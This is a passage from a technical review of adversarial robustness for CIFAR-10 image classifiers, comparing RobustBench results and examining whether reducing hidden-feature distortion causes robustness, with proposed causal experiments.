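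HICAT also had a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, at 2.86 points under ten-step PGD compared with 6.90 for weight perturbation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from less overfitting.

Adding 200,000 generated images raised HICAT's accuracy on this architecture from 54.56% to 61.32%, a gain of 6.8 points, which is nearly three times HICAT's advantage over UIAT. Luo and colleagues compare this result with two methods that used far more data, and conclude that HICAT comes within 0.06 points of the better one. But the figures they give for those methods are lower than the ones on RobustBench. The accuracies below are percentages under AutoAttack.

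| Method | Generated images | WideResNet-28-10, HICAT paper | WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench | WideResNet-70-16, HICAT paper | WideResNet-70-16, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 100 million | 61.38 | 63.38 | 62.20 | 66.10 |
| Pang | 1 million | 57.52 | 61.04 | 60.20 | 63.35 |
| HICAT | 200,000 | 61.32 | – | 62.17 | – |

Going by the leaderboard, HICAT is 2.1 points behind Gowal and colleagues on the smaller network and 3.9 points behind on the larger one. It roughly matches Pang and colleagues on the smaller network. These are still good results for 200,000 images and 100 passes through the data, since the other two methods used 2,000 and 800 passes.

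Luo and colleagues' experiment with 500,000 unlabelled images has a similar problem. HICAT reached 57.55% on WideResNet-28-10, but RobustBench lists the network from Carmon and colleagues, who introduced this set-up in 2019, at 59.53% with the same architecture. Adversarial weight perturbation reached only 53.80% in Luo and colleagues' experiment, while RobustBench lists it at 60.04% with extra data. All the methods in the experiment followed the same training schedule, which makes the comparison consistent but seems to have left the older methods well short of the accuracy they can reach.

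### What raised the best scores

Robustness gains on CIFAR-10 in the 2020s have come mostly from more data and larger networks. These RobustBench entries give AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in percent, using the lowest known figure for each network.

| Training images | 18-layer ResNet | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | – | – | 57.14 |
| With 1 million generated images | 56.66 | 60.73 | 64.20 |
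| With 100 million generated images | 58.50 | 63.38 | 66.10 |
| With 20 or 50 million from a better generator | – | 67.31 | 70.69 |

In the last row, the smaller network used 20 million images and the larger one 50 million. Replacing the 18-layer network with the largest one adds about 7.5 points with either 1 million or 100 million images. On the largest network, generated images add as much as 13.6 points, although the training recipes also differ from row to row. Better images seem to matter more than additional ones, since training on 50 million from a newer diffusion model gave a result 4.6 points higher than training on 100 million from an older one.

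Bartoldson and colleagues' network tops RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. The newest papers on the leaderboard are from 2024, and it doesn't include a higher result that Wu, Song and colleagues published in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. They trained it with TRADES on 50 million generated images, without a feature penalty.

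They also varied the share of generated images in the training of a smaller transformer. With real CIFAR-10 images only, its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85%. With 20% generated images it was 66.73%, and with 90% it was 73.77%. The network trained on generated images alone reached 73.56%, so the 50,000 real photographs added almost nothing, at least directly. (The generator had to learn from real photographs too.)

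Using a larger model and training for longer helped less, and they helped most when combined. The smaller transformer reached 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the data. Tripling the passes raised this to 72.52%, while a larger transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes. The larger transformer reached 74.97% after 10,000 passes.

### Where feature-level methods stand

Latent adversarial training and the triplet loss rank 76th and 77th of the 98 defended networks on RobustBench. Feature scattering ranks 88th and prototypes rank 96th. The clustering defence of Alfarra and colleagues ranks last, with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Their paper had reported 74.04% under PGD for a smaller network.

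LBGAT, which takes its targets from a normally trained network, does better, ranking 68th with a WideResNet-34-10. Its robust accuracy of 52.86% is about the same as that of TRADES on that architecture, so its advantage is almost entirely in clean accuracy, which is 88.22% compared with 84.92% for TRADES.

These rankings partly reflect age, because most of the feature-level entries are from 2019 and 2020 and used no generated images. RobustBench has no entries for CAS, CIFS, robust proxies, or the matching methods of Waseda and colleagues and of Wang, Ye and colleagues. The newer methods are best ranked by their results on 18-layer networks, although most of these figures come from the papers that proposed the methods.

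| Method, 18-layer network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with A3 | None | 84.37 | 47.28 |
| One-sided feature matching, complete method | None | 87.82 | 49.02 |
| TRADES with robust proxies | None | 84.0 | 49.8 |
| ReBAT with robust alignment | None | 82.76 | 51.65 |
| Augmentation recipe on RobustBench | None | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| HICAT | 50,000 | 88.40 | 55.63 |
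| Augmentation recipe on RobustBench | 1 million | 83.53 | 56.66 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 87.35 | 58.50 |

Without generated images, the newer feature-level methods come within one to five points of a good augmentation recipe, and one-sided matching has better clean accuracy. HICAT stands out for its high accuracy on both clean and attacked images using few generated images. The other feature-level methods in the table didn't use generated images, so it is unclear how much of their gain would remain in a network already trained on millions of examples.

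MeanSparse is the only feature-level method near the top of the leaderboard. RobustBench also lists its accuracy under an adaptive attack that bypasses the flattening rule when computing gradients. The table below includes another add-on, a neural ODE block, which processes features by solving a differential equation. Accuracies are in percent.

| Add-on | Original network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
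|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All three gains disappear, and each modified network scores slightly below the one it started from. MeanSparse drops to second place. For the neural ODE block, the evaluators used an existing kind of attack, transferring adversarial examples made on the original network.

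## Do less sensitive features cause robustness?

Madaan and colleagues hypothesize that distortion of the hidden features is the leading cause of adversarial vulnerability, a causal version of the idea behind most feature-level methods. They reason that if any layer suppresses a perturbation completely, the perturbation can't change the prediction. This is true because the later layers then receive the same values as they do for the clean image. But training only reduces distortion, and a partial reduction helps only if it reduces the part of the distortion that changes the prediction. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better than the original hypothesis.

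### What the Lipschitz bound allows

With the network cut in two as f(x) = g(h(x)), the bound that Kumari and colleagues use takes two steps to derive:

$$\|g(h(x+\delta)) - g(h(x))\| \;\le\; L_g\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\| \;\le\; L_g L_h\,\|\delta\|$$

The first step applies the definition of the Lipschitz constant to g, and the second applies it to h. If h at most doubles distances and g at most triples them, the whole network increases them at most sixfold.

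The whole network can be much less sensitive than the bound suggests. Suppose h turns a single pixel value x into two features, 100x and 99x, and g subtracts the second from the first. The features change a lot when x changes, but g cancels nearly all of that change and outputs x, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constants of h and g are about 141 and 1.41, so the bound, which is their product, is about 199.

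Kumari and colleagues estimated these constants on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by comparing the outputs for each image and for nearby points. PGD training lowered the estimate for the whole network, but the estimates for the later parts showed no consistent change. They chose the nearby points by adding random noise instead of searching for the worst ones, so the true constants are probably higher. If the pattern is real, PGD training must have made the features from h change less under perturbation, or change in directions that have little effect on g's output. Only the first explanation fits the hypothesis of Madaan and colleagues.

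### Harmful and harmless movement

A classifier might read two features, z₁ and z₂, and answer "cat" if z₁ − z₂ is positive and "truck" if it is negative. For a cat image, the features are 3.05 and 3.00, so the classifier is right by a margin of 0.05. An attack that lowers z₁ by 0.05 and raises z₂ by 0.05 makes the difference −0.05, so the answer becomes "truck". An attack that raises both features by 10 changes neither the difference nor the answer.

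The harmless attack moves each feature 200 times as far as the harmful one. A penalty on squared movement would therefore be 40,000 times larger for the harmless attack, and training would focus on reducing the movement that does no harm. Normalising the features doesn't help here: if the standard deviation is 10 in both cases, the harmless movement is one standard deviation and the harmful movement is 0.005 standard deviations.

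In a real network, most independent directions in the last hidden layer have no effect on the predicted class. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features in that layer and ten classes. The predicted class depends only on differences between the ten class scores, and these differences depend on at most nine independent directions in feature space. Moving the features along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 503, doesn't change the prediction.

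A general penalty can still be useful. PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss, so the movement it causes should lie much more in the nine harmful directions than it would by chance. A penalty on all movement therefore covers a good deal of harmful movement. How well it works depends on what share of the movement is harmful, which total distortion doesn't measure.

### Networks that don't fit the hypothesis

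Madaan and colleagues measured vulnerability, the average absolute change in a feature under attack, for eight kinds of network. The five shown here include the ones that fit the hypothesis worst. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, vulnerability | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00 | 0.129 | 13.79 | 0.077 |
| Normal, with pruning | 0.00 | 0.091 | 14.30 | 0.037 |
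| Adversarial | 88.03 | 0.045 | 49.85 | 0.050 |
| Adversarial, from a pretrained network | 88.26 | 0.412 | 52.25 | 0.041 |
| Adversarial, with random weights | 88.44 | 0.364 | 51.87 | 0.267 |

On CIFAR-10, pruning without adversarial training halved vulnerability, to well below that of the adversarially trained network, but accuracy under PGD rose by only half a point, which could be noise. A second pruning method gave a vulnerability of 0.035 and an accuracy of 12.28%. On MNIST, adversarial training from a pretrained network gave nine times the vulnerability of ordinary adversarial training but the same robustness.

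Across all eight networks, the rank correlation between low vulnerability and accuracy under PGD is about 0.6 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. These estimates are imprecise with so few networks, but the correlations should be stronger if low vulnerability were a leading cause of robustness.

The mismatch may come from how the measure averages over units, though. On CIFAR-10, pruning removed 76% of the units. If the average counts these as zeros, the remaining features moved by about 0.037/0.24 = 0.15, three times the figure for adversarial training and twice that for normal training.

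It isn't clear whether the average should include the zeros from deleted units. Deleting a unit removes one route by which an attack can reach the output, which is a reason to count them. But the remaining units have to compensate for the deleted ones, usually with larger weights. If a quarter of the units remain and each has four times the weight, a movement of 0.15 per unit changes the output as much as the same movement did in the full network.

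The difference on MNIST is probably due to the scale of the features. The measure uses raw feature values, so features nine times as large, with correspondingly smaller weights in later layers, would account for the whole difference. A long period of normal training could well leave a network with large features. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. That network uses batch normalisation, which limits such rescaling, though its learned multipliers still allow some. Starting from a pretrained network slightly lowered vulnerability on CIFAR-10.

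The network with random weights needs another explanation, because its vulnerability is high on CIFAR-10 too. If the clean and attacked images pass through different random draws of the weights, their features will differ even without an attack.

So these rows are weak evidence against the hypothesis, and the low vulnerability of Madaan and colleagues' own method is weak evidence for it, for the same reason. Measures that correct for scale are more informative, and their results also count against the simple version of the hypothesis. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Waseda and colleagues and by Bashivan and colleagues, the networks with the least sensitive features were not the most robust under AutoAttack.

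### Features that stay useful

There is another way to define a robust feature, which depends on what an attacker can do to its usefulness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function of the image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), which is high if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. A feature is robust if it remains useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

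$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The left side splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\delta} y\big(f(x)-f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the average of the furthest an attack can move the feature against the label. Feature distortion is related only to the second part.

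Suppose one feature is exactly 1 for cats and −1 for trucks, and an attack can move it by 0.8. Its usefulness under attack is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so it is robust. Another feature averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for trucks but varies widely around those averages, and an attack can move it by 0.15. Its usefulness under attack is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. A feature penalty would be lower for the second feature, which moves less than a fifth as far, but only the first remains useful under attack.

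Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they altered an unrelated image until a PGD-trained network's last hidden features were nearly the same for both. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. In the resulting training set, the features that the robust network uses are still informative about the label, while most others should be unrelated to it.

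A new network trained normally on images built with a PGD-trained network was fairly robust on the original test set. A new network trained on images built with a normally trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Neither new network had a feature penalty or saw adversarial examples in training, so the difference came from which features the data made useful. This experiment is an intervention, but it doesn't rule out lower feature sensitivity as the mechanism, since the features of a PGD-trained network are probably also less sensitive to perturbations.

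Their second experiment shows how useful fragile features can be. They gave each training image a small perturbation that made a normally trained network classify it as another class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. Yet networks trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when every image of a class got the same wrong label. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%.

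Some of the 63.3% accuracy may come from robust features that the perturbation changed slightly. That can't explain the 43.7%, because in that version the robust features point to the wrong class, so relying on them would lower test accuracy. Fragile features therefore help predict the correct class, and making a network insensitive to them lowers its clean accuracy.

Two papers criticize this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether noise-like patterns are as useful as natural image features, and argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and cite some that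 Nakkiran constructed. Choosing better features from the data may not be enough to defend against them.

### A theory of how training chooses features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) gives a mathematical model of how a network learns robust or fragile features. In the model, a two-layer convolutional network learns to classify images made of many patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many more contain a weak feature that looks like noise.

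In the simulation, each image has 16 patches. One contains the robust feature at strength 2, and the other 15 contain the fragile feature at strength 1. Because of the shape of the activation function, how fast the network learns a feature early in training depends on the sum of the cubes of that feature's strengths across the patches. This sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the fragile one. In normal training, the network therefore learns the fragile feature faster, and once it classifies the images correctly, there is little loss left to drive further learning.

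The attack can change each patch by up to 1.2. This is enough to erase a feature of strength 1 and replace it with another class's feature, but it only reduces a feature of strength 2 to 0.8. Adversarial training also begins by learning the fragile feature. As the network relies on that feature more, the training attack erases more of it, and learning stalls. The robust feature survives the attack, so the network keeps learning it. In the simulation, this shift came after about 150 passes through the data, and robust accuracy stayed at zero until then.

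Li and Li prove that, in this model, normal training produces a network that misclassifies almost any attacked image, while adversarial training produces a robust one. They also tracked fragile and robust features during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using images built the same way as those of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks mainly learned fragile features under normal training, and adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones.

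In any one patch, the attack can move the robust feature and the fragile one by the same amount, 1.2. Adversarial training succeeds in this model because it selects a feature that is large compared with that movement, without making any feature harder to move. This favours Ilyas and colleagues' definition over simple distortion.

But the theory assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It starts from data with two separate kinds of feature, whose relative strengths determine the outcome. The training attack takes a single step, which can lead to catastrophic overfitting in real networks, and the theorem does not account for that failure. Li and Li suggest studying deeper networks and multi-step attacks next.

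### How sensitive is the answer to one feature?

Feature distortion measures what an attack does to h. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, measure the other half of the network instead. They define a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest change to its value that changes the predicted class, with everything else held fixed. For a neuron i in the last hidden layer, the change needed to make class ŷ overtake class y is

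$$\Delta_i = \frac{s_y - s_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y} - W_{i,y}}$$

where s is a class score and W is the matrix of final weights. If the right class leads by 2 and the neuron's weights for the two classes differ by 0.5, its value has to change by 4. A small Δ means a sensitive neuron.

Movement and sensitivity fit together in a simple way. Class ŷ overtakes class y exactly when

$$\sum_i \frac{z'_i - z_i}{\Delta_i} > 1$$

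where z and z′ are the clean and attacked features. Each term is the share of the lead that one feature's movement uses up. In the cat and truck example, Δ is −0.05 for z₁ and 0.05 for z₂. The small attack gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the answer changes. Raising both features by 10 gives −200 + 200 = 0. A feature penalty limits the size of the numerators but ignores the denominators and the signs.

Suri and Evans found that normally and adversarially trained VGG-19 networks for CIFAR-10 had similar distributions of Δ. This modestly supports the idea that adversarial training works by changing how features respond to input perturbations, since the prediction's sensitivity to single features hardly changed. However, the comparison covers only the last hidden layer and considers neurons one at a time.

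They also built an attack that targets single neurons. It calculates what the network's output would be if one neuron changed by Δ, then searches for a perturbed image that produces this output. On the PGD-trained network at radius 8/255, targeting the most sensitive neuron fooled the network on 15.7% of images. Trying the 16 most sensitive neurons in turn fooled it on 47.9%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary PGD.

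The paper's title overstates this result. The attack perturbs the image to reach a target output, and it can change all 512 features in doing so. The chosen neuron's main role is to set that target. This would also explain why the attack sometimes worked for neurons that hardly vary over the dataset and could never actually change by Δ.

Suri and Evans hoped to improve robustness by pruning sensitive neurons, but removing the most sensitive 20% lowered clean accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. A neuron can be sensitive simply because the network relies on it heavily.

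The next network was trained without adversarial examples, using a penalty that discourages heavy reliance on any one feature. Its clean accuracy was 92.9%, and PGD fooled it on 49.5% of images, slightly fewer than for the PGD-trained network. But the attack on 16 neurons, which was weaker than PGD against the PGD-trained network, fooled this one on 66.9%, so PGD was evidently missing many adversarial examples. This looks like gradient masking, so the experiment doesn't show that lower sensitivity made the network as robust as PGD training does.

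### Swapping attacked features into a clean image

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, but Coppola and Lee (2024) intervene directly on the features in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*. They compute one layer's features for a clean image and for its attacked version, replace a few of the clean channels with the attacked ones, and run the rest of the network on the mixture. If the prediction changes, the attack's effect on those channels was enough to cause the error.

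The experiment used the 16-channel first layer of a normally trained 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, and only images that the network classifies correctly. With Auto-PGD at 8/255, swapping one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. Of the 560 possible sets of three channels, the worst lowered accuracy by 98 points when swapped, while most had little effect.

This is the clearest evidence that feature movement can cause misclassification. It also shows that the harm is uneven, since the same attack moved all 16 channels but most sets of three could move with little effect. The result also depends on the task. In a network that only tells threes from sevens in MNIST, almost half of the first layer's channels had to change before accuracy fell seriously.

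Two other attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, did similar damage only when nearly all the channels were swapped. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so leaving out almost any part of it probably restores the correct prediction. The channels that affected the scores most were still largely the same across all three attacks.

The most harmful channels tended to have the largest weights, which also amplify pixel perturbations the most. So in the first layer, the channels that change most are also, to some extent, the most harmful. Coppola and Lee studied only normally trained networks, so their experiment identifies a cause of particular errors but doesn't establish that training the same channels to change less would make the network robust, since a new attack could use other channels.

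### Which layers matter?

*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that when an attack changes the answer of a 152-layer residual network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the features in the early and middle layers still mostly indicate the original class. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) finds that the probability of the target class rises only in the very last layers, and that an attack on one layer's predictions has little effect on the predictions from layers before or after it. If feature movement caused vulnerability equally in every layer, attacked images should instead look increasingly like the wrong class as they pass through the network.

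This seems to conflict with Coppola and Lee, who could ruin a network's accuracy by changing three channels in its first layer, but the two kinds of experiment use the early features differently. A separate classifier attached to an early layer predicts the class from that layer's features. The network's later layers may respond to quite different directions in those features, and the attack only has to find those directions.

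Training experiments give conflicting evidence about which layers robustness comes from. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* applies adversarial training to only part of a network at a time and finds that all layers contribute and that earlier ones contribute more. But Zhang and colleagues left the first seven layers of a normal network unchanged and still got slightly better results than with end-to-end PGD training. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that robustness in one part of a network can carry over to the rest if the later layers depend on that part strongly enough. The strength of that dependence will vary between networks, which may be one reason for the mixed results.

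*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) starts from a measure by Bhagoji and colleagues. It measures how far an attacker must perturb two images from different classes before a layer gives both the same features, rather than how far the features move. If the attacker can do this within the allowed radius, no classifier that uses those features can get both images right. The measure therefore gives an upper limit on the robust accuracy possible after that layer.

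Two extreme layers show how this differs from distortion. If a layer multiplies every pixel by 1,000, an attack changes its features greatly, but the layer counts as perfectly robust because it loses no information, since the next layer can divide by 1,000. If a layer outputs zero for every image, an attack can't change its features, but no classifier can use them to tell images apart.

Under this measure, any layer that never gives two different images the same features counts as perfectly robust, even if the later layers of a real network can't separate the images using those features. Early convolutional layers usually have many more features than the image has pixels, so they rarely give two images the same features, and all the measured vulnerability comes from the layers that reduce the number of features. Wang and Cullina therefore pass the features through a random linear projection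 to fewer dimensions before comparing them, which gives informative results for the larger layers too.

A random projection makes the measure partly sensitive to total movement again. If it adds the cat and truck classifier's two features together with random weights, a shift of 10 in both will usually change the result far more than the difference of 0.05 that identifies the class, even though the trained classifier would have ignored that shift. The projected measure thus describes how easily a generic later layer could use a layer's features, which may not match how the actual network uses them.

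### An experiment to separate cause from by-product

A network that keeps its prediction under attack must have fairly steady class scores, so the features just before them can't move far in directions that would change its prediction. Any robust network will therefore have somewhat steady features, whatever made it robust. Zhao and colleagues come closest to a causal test, because they triggered catastrophic overfitting by rewarding feature distortion and prevented it by penalising distortion. But they used FGSM-style training, where the penalty may only prevent catastrophic overfitting.

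A better test would start from PGD training, where catastrophic overfitting is much less of a concern, and reduce harmful and harmless feature movement separately. At the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, one group of networks would have a penalty on movement in the nine directions that affect the predicted class, and another group would have one on movement in the other 503. Training would recompute these directions as the final layer's weights change but treat them as constants when computing the gradient, so that the network couldn't lower the penalty just by rotating those weights. Both penalties would use features normalised by their variation over clean images and would reduce movement by the same proportion.

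The penalty on the nine directions is almost a penalty on the class scores, so it should help, and it mainly serves to check that the penalties are strong enough to matter. The other group tests whether less movement makes a network robust in general. If those networks don't also improve, even though their features are much steadier, then total distortion is the wrong target at this layer. The same test is possible at earlier layers, but the harmful directions there differ from image to image and have to be computed from the gradients of the score differences.

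A second test would check whether an existing feature penalty works through steadier features at all. For each attacked image, it would restore the movement that the penalty removed:

$$\tilde z = z + c\,(z' - z)$$

Here c is the baseline's average movement divided by the penalised network's. If the penalty cut average movement from 0.4 to 0.2, c would be 2. The later layers then classify z̃. If the penalised network's advantage over the baseline disappears, the advantage depended on the smaller movement. If most of the advantage remains, training with the penalty must have changed the direction of the movement or how the later layers respond to it.

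Both tests need several random seeds and strong attacks, and they should measure how far the features move under every attack. LAFEAT can fool a network more often than PGD while moving its features less, so measuring movement under PGD alone could make a penalty look more or less effective than it is.
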